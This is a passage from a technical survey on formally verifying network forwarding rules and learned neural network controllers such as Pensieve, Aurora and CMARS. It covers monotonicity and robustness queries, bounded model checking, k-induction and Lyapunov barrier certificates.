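Boufkhad and colleagues add a measure of rule overlap, k, the largest number of distinct rules that any one header matches. They found that k was between 5 and 15 in collections of hundreds to thousands of rules on several fields, and 8 for the address prefixes that networks announce to each other through BGP. They suggest that k stays low because networks are hierarchical, with more specific rules at lower levels, so k should not exceed the number of levels.

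A low k limits the number of classes. Each class corresponds to a different set of matching rules, and no set has more than k members, so n rules produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

classes. This is the formula for a layer of ReLUs, with the overlap k in place of the number of inputs d. By itself it is not a tight limit, since 1,000 rules with k = 8 could still have about 2 × 10¹⁹ classes. Real tables stay far below it because of nesting and shared actions.

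A trained layer lacks the structure that makes real forwarding tables easier to verify. A typical forwarding rule matches a small part of the header space, but a first-layer ReLU is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so a single input can activate most of the layer. With two or more inputs, any two of these boundaries cross unless they are exactly parallel, and ordinary training does not push them to be parallel. Both verification problems are hard in the worst case, but engineers have organized real forwarding tables in a way that avoids the worst case.

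An unsuitable algorithm can be impractically slow even on a table whose rules overlap little. Boufkhad and colleagues give an example with 4-bit headers in which a switch drops everything that matches `1111`, `1110`, `110*`, `10**` or `0***`, and a last rule sends any other packet back to the same switch. Header space analysis checks whether a loop is possible by intersecting the complements of the first five expressions. For L-bit headers, this can generate 2ᴸ intermediate expressions, although there are only L + 1 classes. Counting is much quicker. The five expressions are disjoint and cover all 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 headers, so the last rule never applies. Boufkhad and colleagues use counts like this in an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of rules and classes.

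### Rechecking after a change

The small number of classes also makes rule changes quick to check. In APKeep, for example, a new rule that denies packets the device already denies changes no classes. If a new rule changes how some packets are treated, APKeep splits only the classes those packets belong to, then merges any classes that have become identical. On each dataset Zhang and colleagues tried, it checked at least 90 per cent of rule changes for loops in under 250 microseconds.

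Link failures affect many more packets. Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad (2017) built *Delta-net* partly because earlier verifiers struggled with operations that affect many packet classes. APKeep can now analyze link failures quickly. In a network with 1.12 million rules, it took 1.37 milliseconds on average to work out what would happen to the packets on a failed link and check them for loops.

Retraining a neural network has much wider effects. In the two-neuron example, suppose that retraining changes a single constant, so that the first ReLU computes x − 0.25 instead of x − 0.2. The table becomes:

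| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| both ReLUs inactive | 0.3, up to x = 0.2 | 0.3, up to x = 0.25 |
| only the first active | 0.5 − x | 0.55 − x |
| both active | 0.2 − 0.5x | 0.25 − 0.5x |

All three rows have changed. The old network provably slowed the sender whenever x was at least 0.55, but the new one leaves the rate unchanged at x = 0.55, so the property is now false. Real training adjusts nearly all the weights at every step, so it can move every boundary and change every formula. Properties that hold partway through training may no longer hold by the end.

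Some of the earlier verification work may still be useful after retraining. The old network's output never rose above −0.05 in the range that matters, so the proof still holds if retraining changes the output there by less than 0.05. If the change is larger, the verifier can start from the same splits but has to recompute the bounds.

Fast rechecking is also less urgent for a neural controller. Its weights change only when someone retrains it, so a check that takes hours may be acceptable if it runs only before each release.

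### Binarised networks

Binarised neural networks fall between forwarding rules and ordinary neural networks. Their weights and activations take only two values, usually +1 and −1. If the inputs are also bits, the network computes a function from bits to bits, as a forwarding table does, and the methods for packet headers apply directly.

A binarised neuron counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights and produces +1 if the count reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron has inputs a, b and c, weights +1, +1 and −1, and a threshold of two agreements. If +1 stands for "true", the neuron produces +1 exactly when

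(a and b) or (a and not c) or (b and not c).

A SAT solver can work with this formula directly. For neurons with many inputs, the encoding adds variables that track the count.

Binary decision diagrams suit a single neuron well. Suppose a neuron reads 32 bits and needs at least 16 agreements. The diagram tests the bits one at a time and only has to track how many have agreed so far, so it needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 nodes. A union of wildcard expressions for the same set would need about 601 million expressions, one for each choice of 16 bits out of 32. The verifier can also use the diagram to count the inputs that trigger an action, not just check whether any exist.

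A whole network is harder because, if the next layer combines 32 such neurons, the diagram may have to track 32 counts at once, and its size can grow exponentially. A neuron with a threshold of one agreement computes an "or" condition, so the network can still encode SAT formulas if neurons may ignore some of their inputs. Binarising the weights therefore removes the real-number arithmetic but leaves the worst-case difficulty.

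Binarised neural networks work by comparing bits, counting them and testing a threshold. These operations are simple, which makes the networks candidates for running inside programmable switches. If such a neural network reads only header bits and decides whether to drop a packet, a verifier that can build a decision diagram for the set of dropped headers can treat the neural network as an access-control list and trace packets through it.

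Aurora and Pensieve don't fit this pattern because their observations are measurements, such as delay and download speed, which an engineer would first have to convert into bits. The binarised controller would also be a new policy that needs its own training and might perform worse.

### Stating the property

The property "host A can never reach host B" needs no thresholds. To verify that a neural controller will "reduce the rate when loss is high", someone must first decide what counts as high loss, how large the reduction must be and which values the other observations may take.

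Comparing two runs of the policy avoids some of these decisions. Zangooei and colleagues write such properties as

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

for every observation x in the chosen range and every allowed change s. Here π is the policy, f compares the two actions and d is a tolerance. For monotonicity, s increases one observation and f measures how far the action moves in the wrong direction. An engineer can then require that more loss never leads to a higher rate, without saying what high loss is. For robustness, every observation may change by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the resulting change in the action.

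The two-neuron network passes the monotonicity test with zero tolerance, because y never increases as the queue fills. If x changes by up to 0.1, y can change by up to 0.1, so the robustness property holds for d = 0.1 and fails for d = 0.05. Neither result means much unless the engineer has a reason for choosing that d. Zangooei and colleagues also include a tolerance in monotonicity, so that small, legitimate fluctuations don't count as violations.

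## What can be proved about a single decision of a learned network controller?

A single decision is the easiest part of a learned controller's behaviour to verify. Verifying it requires the neural network and a set of possible observations, but not a model of how the link or the playback buffer will respond. Researchers began with individual observations and measured how far each could change before the controller chose a different action.

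### Checks around chosen observations

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), applied a mixed-integer solver to a trained Pensieve network supplied by Pensieve's developers. They built on *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), which had defined and verified several properties of Pensieve. This version of Pensieve chooses its bitrate at random according to probabilities, so the solver checked which bitrate was most likely.

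They chose two observations. One was an invented steady case, with a constant download speed and an average amount of buffered video. The other was an uncertain case from the test data, in which Pensieve gave several bitrates a high probability. For each, they looked for the smallest change, as a share of each input's range, that could alter the most likely bitrate.

| Inputs allowed to change | Steady case | Uncertain case |
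|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| All download speeds and download times | 20.0% | 6.2% |
| All download speeds | 28.8% | 8.5% |
| Buffer level | 33.5% | 14.0% |

In the steady case, therefore, no combination of changes of up to 8 per cent can alter the decision. Establishing this took 21 seconds.

Dethise and colleagues also let some inputs take any value. The sizes of the upcoming chunks did not affect the decision in either case, so Pensieve would favour the same bitrate even if the 750 kbps version of the next chunk were as large as the 4,300 kbps version. Arbitrary download speeds could change the decision in both cases. With arbitrary download times, the solver returned no result for the steady case within an hour. When only the four most recent times could vary, it proved in about seven seconds that the decision would stay the same.

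Another of their proofs covers many more inputs than those close to one observation. Earlier tests had suggested that Pensieve almost never picks 1,200 kbps, even when conditions suit it. Dethise and colleagues proved that if the last four measured speeds are all 1,200 kbps, that bitrate is never the most likely choice, whatever the other inputs are. Pensieve may still pick it occasionally, because it draws its choice at random. Their introduction states the result for all inputs, but the proof they describe assumes those four speeds.

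The margins in the table are harder to generalize. The margin in the uncertain case is about 30 to 50 per cent of that in the steady case, depending on which inputs may change, and neither margin can be assumed to hold for another observation. An operator who wanted assurance across the whole range would have to choose observations and check each separately.

### Comparing two runs of the same policy

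diffRL, the framework by Zangooei and colleagues, avoids this by leaving both the observation and the action open. As described earlier, its properties require f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d throughout a chosen range. With y for the action at x and z for the action at x + s, the two kinds of property take these forms:

| Property | Allowed change s | f(y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | every input, by up to ε either way | size of y − z |
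| Monotonicity, action should rise with input i | input i alone, upwards by up to ε | y − z |
| Monotonicity, action should fall with input i | input i alone, upwards by up to ε | z − y |

(Their general definition prints z − y for the rising case, which would limit the rise instead of the fall. Their Aurora property has the correct order.)

If the tolerance d is zero, proving monotonicity over small steps also proves it over larger ones. If a 1 per cent rise in download speed never lowers the bitrate anywhere in the range, a 10 per cent rise can't lower it either, because it consists of small steps that each leave the bitrate the same or higher. This argument fails with a positive tolerance, because each step could lower the bitrate by up to d and these drops could add up.

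To check a property, diffRL gives the solver two copies of the neural network with identical weights. One copy receives x and the other receives x + s, and the solver can choose any permitted x and s.

Verification is difficult because either copy might choose any action. In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) handled this by adding binary variables that record which action has the highest score. The interfaces of specialized neural verifiers didn't accept such variables, so the researchers used a general mixed-integer solver. It took 0.87 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons, but could take hours for larger networks.

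diffRL instead makes a separate query for every pair of actions that would break the property. Each query names the two winning actions in advance, which reduces the choice of action to a list of comparisons between scores. Suppose a policy chooses among three bitrates according to the download speed x, from 0 to 1, with these scores:

- low: 0.4 − x
- medium: x − 0.8
- high: 0

The bitrate should never fall when x rises by up to 0.1. It can fall in three ways, so there are three queries.

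1. From medium to low: medium wins only if x is at least 0.8, and low wins only if x + s is at most 0.4. Since s is never negative, this is impossible.
2. From high to low: high wins from 0.4 to 0.8, and low wins up to 0.4. The only solution is x = 0.4 with s = 0, where the two scores tie.
3. From high to medium: with x = 0.75 and s = 0.1, the policy chooses high at 0.75 and medium at 0.85. This is a real violation.

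The split loses nothing, because the property fails exactly when at least one of the pairs can occur. However, the inequalities that Zangooei and colleagues print allow ties, which can cause false alarms. In the second query, both copies receive the same input, so the bitrate doesn't actually fall. A user can detect such a false alarm by running the real policy on both inputs.

### Pensieve and the effect of training

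Zangooei and colleagues tested three controllers with three solvers: Marabou, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi and alpha-beta-CROWN. Each solver had 600 seconds per query to either prove that the forbidden pair of actions never occurs or find a counterexample.

The Pensieve queries checked two monotonicity properties, that neither a higher download speed nor a fuller buffer lowers the bitrate, and one robustness property, that small changes to the inputs don't move the bitrate far in either direction. Inputs could change by up to 0.01. The nominal tolerance was three bitrate levels, but the queries counted a change of exactly three as a violation. This leaves six forbidden pairs of bitrate levels for each monotonicity property and twelve for robustness.

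This is a lenient standard. A policy that responded to a slight rise in download speed by dropping from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps would pass, because that is a fall of only two levels. The proofs rule out gross errors but still permit some behaviour that a viewer could notice.

The study compared a Pensieve network of 103,174 parameters with one of 27,142. Their rewards were almost the same throughout training, but the verifier left about 45 per cent fewer queries undecided for the smaller network. An engineer who expects to verify a controller therefore has good reason to try a smaller network first.

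Using more than one solver also helped. Marabou could not handle Pensieve's structure, which processes groups of inputs separately, so only the other two solvers could be used. About 60 per cent of the settled queries for the larger network, and about 35 per cent for the smaller one, were decided in time by one solver but not the other.

Zangooei and colleagues also verified six versions of each network, from its random starting weights to its weights after 150,000 training steps. For the larger network, early versions lowered the bitrate in response to a rise in download speed more often than later ones did, and the share of proved queries increased with training. But a few violations remained at the end, and some queries proved for one version had counterexamples in a later one. Training maximizes reward, and nothing in the reward preserves a property that happens to hold, so engineers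 have to repeat the proof for the version they release.

Later versions were sometimes also harder to verify. The share of undecided queries varied between versions of the same network over the same input range, and Zangooei and colleagues attribute this to more complicated boundaries between the policy's actions.

### A jump from 3 units to 29

CMARS divides the capacity of a mobile network among slices, which are groups of users with similar service requirements. It assigns each slice a number of radio resource units, with the goal of using as few as possible while meeting the slice's service agreement. Its 19 inputs, all scaled to between 0 and 1, include signal quality, recent breaches of the agreement and demand from other slices.

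Zangooei and colleagues checked that CMARS doesn't increase a slice's allocation when other slices need more, doesn't reduce it when the signal gets worse, and doesn't change it much when the inputs change slightly. They tested networks with two or three layers of 32 neurons and 15 or 30 possible allocations. A violation required a change of at least 8 units with 15 possible allocations and at least 16 units with 30.

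The most striking counterexample came from a two-layer neural network with 30 possible allocations. Changing each input by at most 0.001, a tenth of a per cent of its range, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The communications network was lightly loaded, with few active devices, little traffic and no recent breaches, so the controller would have given nearly all the capacity to a slice with almost no demand.

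In another counterexample, with queues about half full and many devices active, a small change cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. The score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so the switch wasn't the result of a near-tie between scores. The 2023 workshop paper had already reported a similar fault in an earlier CMARS network, where a change of 0.0001 moved the allocation by 16 units.

Ordinary testing would probably miss such narrow faults, because it would need one input that happens to fall close to the boundary and a second on the other side, whereas a solver searches for both inputs together.

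Extra layers did not make CMARS safer. With 15 allocations, the three-layer network had substantially more violations than the two-layer one, and the solvers left more of its queries undecided. With 30 allocations, both networks mostly satisfied the properties.

The solvers again had different strengths. On the three-layer network with 15 allocations, Marabou found more violations than the mixed-integer solver. With 30 allocations, the mixed-integer solver proved more queries than Marabou and found the same number of violations. A user who doesn't know whether a property holds has good reason to run both.

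### Aurora and the meaning of coverage

Aurora's actions are continuous, so they cannot be listed and split into pairs. Its neural network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the controller draws the change in sending rate. Zangooei and colleagues checked whether slightly different inputs could turn an increase in sending rate into a decrease, or the reverse. They counted a violation if the mean was at least 0.25 for one set of inputs and at most −0.25 for the other.

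The distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. If two senders draw independently with means of exactly 0.25 and −0.25, the chance that the first speeds up and the second slows down is about 0.69², or 48 per cent, although the paper gives about 40 per cent. The violation can still be mild, because with the original Aurora's scaling a mean of 0.25 raises the rate by about 0.6 per cent and a mean of −0.25 lowers it by about the same amount.

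The solvers checked three properties. Neither a larger share of acknowledged packets nor a lower latency ratio should turn an increase into a decrease. Changes of up to 0.01 in any of the inputs should not turn an increase into a decrease or vice versa.

| Share of each input's range | Marabou | Mixed-integer solver | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | all three proved | all three proved | all three proved |
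| 100% | undecided | all three refuted | undecided |

The mixed-integer solver showed that all three properties are false on the full range. An operator who used only Marabou or alpha-beta-CROWN would have seen reassuring results, with three proofs and no counterexamples.

The proofs cover only about 4 per cent of the input space for this version of Aurora. The 70 per cent figure applies to each input separately, and there are nine inputs (three statistics for each of three intervals), so the fraction covered is 0.7⁹. The fractions for Pensieve are smaller still, because 19 of its inputs can vary once all six bitrates are available.

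| Share of each range | Volume with 9 inputs | Volume with 19 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 39% | 14% |

To cover half the volume with nine inputs, a proof would have to include about 93 per cent of each range.

Real observations aren't spread evenly over the input space, so a proof that covers 4 per cent of the volume might apply to nearly all the observations in ordinary use or to hardly any, depending on which parts it leaves out. Zangooei and colleagues trim each range equally at both ends, so keeping 70 per cent of a range means removing the lowest and highest 15 per cent.

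This choice is awkward for Aurora because an uncongested link produces observations at the edge of the ranges for both the latency ratio and the share of acknowledged packets. The latency ratio is 1, its lowest possible value, when delay is at its minimum, and the share of acknowledged packets is 1, its highest possible value, when nothing is lost. If the ranges end at these limits, the 70 per cent proofs exclude uncongested links as well as the most heavily congested ones.

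Pensieve has a similar problem. The rule about fuller buffers matters most when the buffer is nearly empty, but a proof at 80 per cent coverage leaves out the lowest tenth of the buffer's range. The solvers answered most Pensieve queries at 60 to 80 per cent coverage, but left more undecided as coverage approached 100 per cent and the queries included the extreme conditions that an operator is likely to worry about.

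### Did earlier tools check only points?

Zangooei and colleagues present their main advance as verifying properties over ranges instead of "point properties", in which both the observation and the reference action are fixed constants. They classify the earlier work of Dethise and colleagues as verifying point properties, along with whiRL, the tool Eliyahu and colleagues used to verify Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM.

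The description fits the robustness margins in Dethise and colleagues' table, but not their proof about 1,200 kbps, which fixed only four inputs and left the rest free. It also doesn't fit *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), which developed whiRL further. That paper defined excellent conditions for Aurora as every latency gradient between −ε and ε, every latency ratio between 1 and 1 + ε, and every sending ratio equal to 1. In another query, the sending ratios could lie anywhere between 1 and a user-chosen limit of at least 2.

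These queries showed which conditions led to failure, which no single point could show. Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora policies to similar average rewards, then looked outside the training conditions for cases of heavy loss in which a policy failed to slow down. The policies had different weaknesses. Some failed only when the highest sending ratio in the recent history was at least twice the lowest, while in others failure depended on how large the ratios were.

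The criticism about coverage is still fair. A query that fixes even one input covers zero percent of the input space's volume, however much the other inputs vary, and the latency ranges were narrow. Zangooei and colleagues had described the earlier work more accurately in 2023, as limited to "a constrained subset of the input space".

diffRL adds the comparison of two runs over wide ranges of all the inputs at once. The older queries required an engineer to name a situation and a wrong response to it, such as slowing down in excellent conditions, but comparing two runs requires neither.

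### What a passing policy may still do

A policy that always chooses 300 kbps satisfies all three Pensieve properties. It never lowers the bitrate when the download speed rises, because its bitrate never changes. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the checks only for policies that already earn good rewards in training. An operator needs both the proof and the reward because they measure different things.

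A counterexample can also rely on inputs that never occur. diffRL lets inputs vary independently within their ranges, but real measurements depend on one another. Its first Pensieve property raises the download speed but leaves the download time unchanged. In practice, a faster download takes less time unless the chunk is larger. Some of CMARS's inputs are counts of users, which can change only by whole numbers, so a shift of 0.001 may not be possible.

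As with an environment model that allows too much, the extra combinations leave every proof valid, but an engineer has to decide whether a violation could really happen. If it couldn't, the engineer can add a constraint that excludes it and rerun the query. Otherwise, the counterexample may help in retraining the policy.

The Aurora that diffRL verified is also a retrained version, which uses ReLU instead of tanh and performs comparably. Its input covers the last three intervals instead of ten, and its layers have 128 neurons, whereas the version that Amir and colleagues verified has a single layer of 48. Networks with similar performance can respond differently to unusual inputs, so neither the proofs nor the counterexamples carry over to the original.

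Dethise and colleagues met the same obstacle with RL-Cache, a learned policy that decides which files a content server should keep. They replaced its smooth activation function with a piecewise-linear one, without retraining. They found the difference generally negligible in practice but acknowledge that the substitution weakens the guarantee.

A policy can pass all of these checks and still control a link badly. Suppose a sender speeds up gradually when the queue is short and slows down gradually when it is long. This policy is monotone and robust. But if the sender learns the queue length late, it keeps speeding up after the queue has filled and keeps slowing down after the queue has emptied. Its rate may then swing up and down indefinitely, even though each decision is reasonable given the observation it was based on.

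## What can be proved about a learned controller's behaviour over time?

A proof that the sending rate won't swing up and down indefinitely has to cover whole runs, meaning sequences of observations and actions. It therefore requires a model of the environment as well as the neural network.

### The controller and the link as one system

In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues set out how to do this for learned network controllers and built the tool whiRL on that basis. They describe the closed loop in four parts:

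- a state space, which contains every input the neural network could receive
- a condition I(x), true of the states in which a run may start
- a transition relation T(x, x′), true if state x′ can directly follow state x
- the property, given either as bad states B(x) that no run may enter or as good states G(x) that every run must eventually reach

The transition relation takes the most work, because it has to include the link's response to the controller's action. Take the two-neuron controller from the earlier examples, whose input x is the fullness of a queue and whose output y is the change in the sender's rate. Suppose, crudely, that the queue follows the rate change directly:

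x′ = x + 0.5y + w,

where w, between −0.05 and 0.05, stands for other people's traffic. The controller's three linear pieces then give three pieces for the whole loop:

| Fullness now | Fullness one step later |
|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | x + 0.15 + w |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5x + 0.25 + w |
| above 0.6 | 0.75x + 0.1 + w |

Without other traffic, the queue settles at half full, where y is zero.

Suppose the engineer doesn't know how bursty the other traffic is and lets w reach 0.3 to be safe. The verifier can then report a run in which the queue goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to completely full. If the real w never exceeds 0.05, this counterexample is spurious because the run can't happen, though any proof under the wide model still holds. A model that is too narrow is worse because its proofs may not hold on the real link. With w limited to 0.05, a verifier can prove that a queue that starts at most half full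 never rises above 0.6, but the queue still overflows on a link where w reaches 0.3.

The model that Eliyahu and colleagues use for Aurora has no link capacity and no queue, so apart from the shared history, it lets the newest measurements take almost any value. A property proved in this model therefore holds for any link, but a counterexample may occur only on a link that behaves very strangely.

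### Searching every run of up to k steps

If the state space were small, a computer could follow every transition and look for a bad state. A neural controller's state space is infinite, so whiRL uses bounded model checking, which limits the length of the run instead. The verifier looks for states x₁ to xₖ that satisfy

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If it finds some, they form a run that starts properly, obeys the model and contains a bad state.

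To refute a claim that something good eventually happens, the verifier looks for a loop that contains no good state. This search misses runs that avoid the good states forever without repeating themselves.

whiRL puts k copies of the neural network side by side and passes them to the verifier Marabou as one large network. In the resulting verification query, condition P requires the first copy's input to be an initial state and each later input to be a possible successor of the one before. P has to refer to the copies' outputs as well as their inputs, because the next state depends on the action. Condition Q requires at least one of the k states to be bad. With n neurons, the worst case is 2ᵏⁿ combinations, so Eliyahu and colleagues start with a small k and raise it for as long as time allows.

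### Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM in short runs

For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues let runs start in any state, since a congestion controller should recover from any of them. They checked four properties. "Excellent conditions" means almost no queueing delay and no loss. "Heavy loss" means the sender sends at least twice as many packets as arrive while delay stays near its minimum, which can happen on a link with a very small buffer.

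| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| In lasting excellent conditions, Aurora doesn't keep its rate unchanged for ever | no counterexample up to k = 10 |
| In lasting excellent conditions, it eventually raises its rate | false, counterexample at k = 2 |
| Under heavy loss, it cuts its rate at once | false, counterexample at k = 1 |
| Under lasting heavy loss, it eventually cuts its rate | no counterexample up to k = 8 |

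In the second counterexample, Aurora keeps cutting its rate on an idle link until it reaches the lowest rate allowed, and stays there. A sender that slows down on an uncongested link will keep observing low delay and no loss, so a real link could well produce this run, and it is probably not a false alarm caused by a permissive model. The counterexample also shows that the first property is weak, because a controller that always slows down satisfies it.

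In the third counterexample, Aurora holds its rate steady while losses are high and fluctuating. The fourth property allows a slower reaction. Its queries took longer as the runs they covered grew, from seconds up to k = 3 to minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. The researchers stopped the queries for k = 9 and 10, which were still running after 24 hours.

Aurora satisfied the first and fourth properties after the first of seven training episodes, but further training did not make it satisfy the other two. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward penalizes a few kinds of failure so heavily that the policy quickly learns to avoid those but not the others.

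Pensieve's results fit that explanation. Its inputs include the number of chunks left in the video, which falls at every step, so no state repeats and a search for loops can't find any. whiRL instead looked for short videos that Pensieve streams badly from start to finish. For every k from 2 to 8, it found a video of 4(k + 1) seconds in which Pensieve requests every chunk after the first at the lowest bitrate, even though downloads are fast and the buffer is well stocked. It found no video in that range for which Pensieve keeps choosing higher bitrates while downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. Pensieve's reward penalizes stalls heavily, which would explain why it errs toward low bitrates.

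DeepRM failed three of its four properties at k = 1. The test system had 10 units of processor capacity and 10 units of memory. Small jobs needed one unit of each for one time step, and large jobs needed all 10 units of each for 20 steps. The paper is inconsistent about which property held. It names the first property, that DeepRM doesn't wait when half the capacity is free and five small jobs are queueing, but describes the second, that DeepRM starts a single large job when the cluster is empty. Amir and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later reported that the small-job property held, though they describe the cluster as completely free rather than half free.

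whiRL 2.0 also showed why DeepRM fails. The tool can drop chosen inputs from a query by letting them take any value. With the inputs for resource use left free, it proved within seconds that DeepRM prefers starting job number two to waiting whenever the queue contains five identical jobs. DeepRM therefore never waits in that situation, even when the cluster is full and waiting is the only sensible choice. The earlier counterexamples were instances of this general rule rather than isolated mistakes.

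Eliyahu and colleagues caution that some of the original systems already override the neural network when it might act badly, so the faults may not reach users.

### From k steps to runs of any length

Even a search up to k = 10 leaves open what happens at step 11. An invariant closes this gap. It is a condition φ that satisfies two requirements:

- every initial state satisfies φ
- if x satisfies φ and T(x, x′) holds, then x′ satisfies φ

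If no bad state satisfies φ, no run can reach one. In the queue example, "at most 0.9 full" is an invariant for any run that starts at or below that level, because the next value is at most 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.825. A verifier can check this with a single copy of the neural network, and the conclusion covers runs of any length.

Finding a useful invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can always do it. A true property is often not an invariant by itself, because an unreachable state can satisfy it and lead directly to one that violates it. The engineer then has to find a stricter condition that excludes such unreachable states.

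k-induction avoids some of this work by looking at several steps together. For a claim that something good eventually happens, whiRL 2.0 looks for k consecutive states of which none is good:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ),

where ¬ means "not". The formula doesn't mention initial states, so an UNSAT answer applies to every stretch of every run. Suppose the claim is that the queue always falls below 0.7 again. The slowest possible descent from a full queue is

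1, 0.9, 0.825, 0.769, 0.727, 0.695.

At most five consecutive states can therefore be at or above 0.7, so the query is SAT for k = 5 and UNSAT for k = 6. The UNSAT result proves the claim for unlimited time. A SAT result alone neither proves nor refutes the claim, because a longer run might still reach a good state. whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking, which can refute a property, and k-induction, which can prove one. It raises k until one of them succeeds or time runs out.

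Amir and colleagues used this method to prove Aurora's fourth property at k = 5 in about four and a half hours. The proof covers infinite runs, while the earlier search timed out at nine steps without proving anything about longer runs.

The guarantee is still modest, because it ensures that Aurora cuts its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions during lasting heavy loss, but sets no minimum size for the cut. A sender that repeatedly raised its rate by 5 per cent four times and then cut it by 0.1 per cent would satisfy the guarantee, although its rate would grow by about 21 per cent every five steps. To exclude this, the property would have to include the rate itself, which is not one of Aurora's inputs.

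Amir and colleagues report a second proof, at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in lasting excellent conditions, but Eliyahu and colleagues refuted a property with the same wording. If a run can loop between two states without a rate increase, it can contain any number of such states in a row, and the k-induction query would be SAT for every k. The two results therefore can't both be true of the same neural network under the same model. Retraining may have produced a different network, or the encodings may have differed. Either way, neither verdict should be quoted as a fact about "Aurora" in general.

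The Pensieve proof is narrower than its description. Amir and colleagues describe the property as lowering the resolution in poor conditions, and report proving it at k = 1 in about 20 minutes. Their formal version fixes the buffer at four seconds and the previous chunk at the second-lowest bitrate, and uses download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof shows only that Pensieve doesn't pick the highest bitrate under these conditions, so it could still pick the second highest.

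whiRL 2.0 also helps the user look for invariants. The user chooses a template, such as "in excellent conditions, Aurora never cuts its rate by more than b", and the tool finds the tipping point for b by binary search, calling the verifier at each step. A bound that holds for every input in a range also holds at every step of every run that stays in that range. The search takes seconds, but it only adjusts numbers in a template that a person has written.

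### Following the set of reachable states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system can reach in one step, and then repeats the computation from that set. Li and colleagues note in their alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial that exact sets generally cannot be computed for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, so tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the exact ones.

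The excess can build up quickly. Suppose the queue is between 0.2 and 0.6 full and there is no other traffic. The true range one step later is 0.35 to 0.55. Simple interval arithmetic treats x and y as independent, with y between −0.1 and 0.3, and gets 0.15 to 0.75. This is wider than the starting range, so repeating the calculation makes the queue appear to spread out when it is settling down. Bound propagation gives tighter ranges, but some error usually remains and carries into every later step.

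*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) points out that most tools overestimate twice, once for the neural network and once for the environment. The researchers also found that the excess is hard to predict, since two controllers for the same system that differ only in their weights can give very different results. Their remedy was to train a different kind of policy. They regarded a task with 12 state variables as complex, whereas Aurora has 30 inputs, although most of these are past measurements that shift by one place at each step.

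Reachable sets work well for questions about a fixed number of steps, such as whether a queue can overflow in the next ten. They can be used to prove a property for unlimited time only if the set computed at some step fits inside an earlier one, because the system can then never leave the sets already computed.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate replaces the long run with a function V that assigns a number to each state, so that a condition on single steps settles what happens in the long term. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy in a system with friction. Let g(x) be the state that follows x. In the version that Li and colleagues give, V is zero at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and for some κ above 0

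V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for every x in a region that the system doesn't leave. V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, and the system approaches the resting point.

For the queue without other traffic, V can be the distance from half full, |x − 0.5|. In the table of the loop, this distance shrinks by at least 30 per cent per step, so κ = 0.3 works. Since |x − 0.5| equals ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), the inequality can be written as a small ReLU network, and a verifier can check it like any other single-step query.

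Other traffic can add as much as 0.05 to the distance, so the condition becomes V(x′) ≤ 0.7V(x) + 0.05. If V(x) is at most 1/6, then V(x′) is too, because 0.7/6 + 0.05 = 1/6. A queue that is between one third and two thirds full therefore always stays in that range, though it may never settle at exactly one half.

A barrier certificate proves only safety. It is a function that assigns every unsafe state a value above some threshold and every initial state a value below it, and it must satisfy a step condition that prevents any run from crossing the threshold. For the claim that the queue's fullness x never exceeds 0.9, x itself is such a function.

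Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine both ideas to prove that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, V has to meet three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every initial state.
2. V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.
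3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.

If V starts at or below β, it can only fall until the system reaches the goal, so the system never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling by ε forever, and the system must eventually reach the goal.

The distance from half full meets these conditions for a queue that starts between 0.1 and 0.9 full, must never reach 0.95 and should end up between 0.35 and 0.65. They hold with β = 0.4, α = 0.45 and ε = 0.0125, even when there is other traffic. The queue is therefore guaranteed to reach the target range within (0.4 − 0.15)/0.0125 = 20 steps. It needs at most seven, so the certificate's bound is correct but loose.

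### A spacecraft that docks

Mandal and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark in which a small spacecraft docks with another. The state has two numbers for position and two for velocity, and the neural network sets the thrust in two directions. The spacecraft must reach the docking area while staying below a speed limit of about 0.2 metres per second, which rises slightly with distance.

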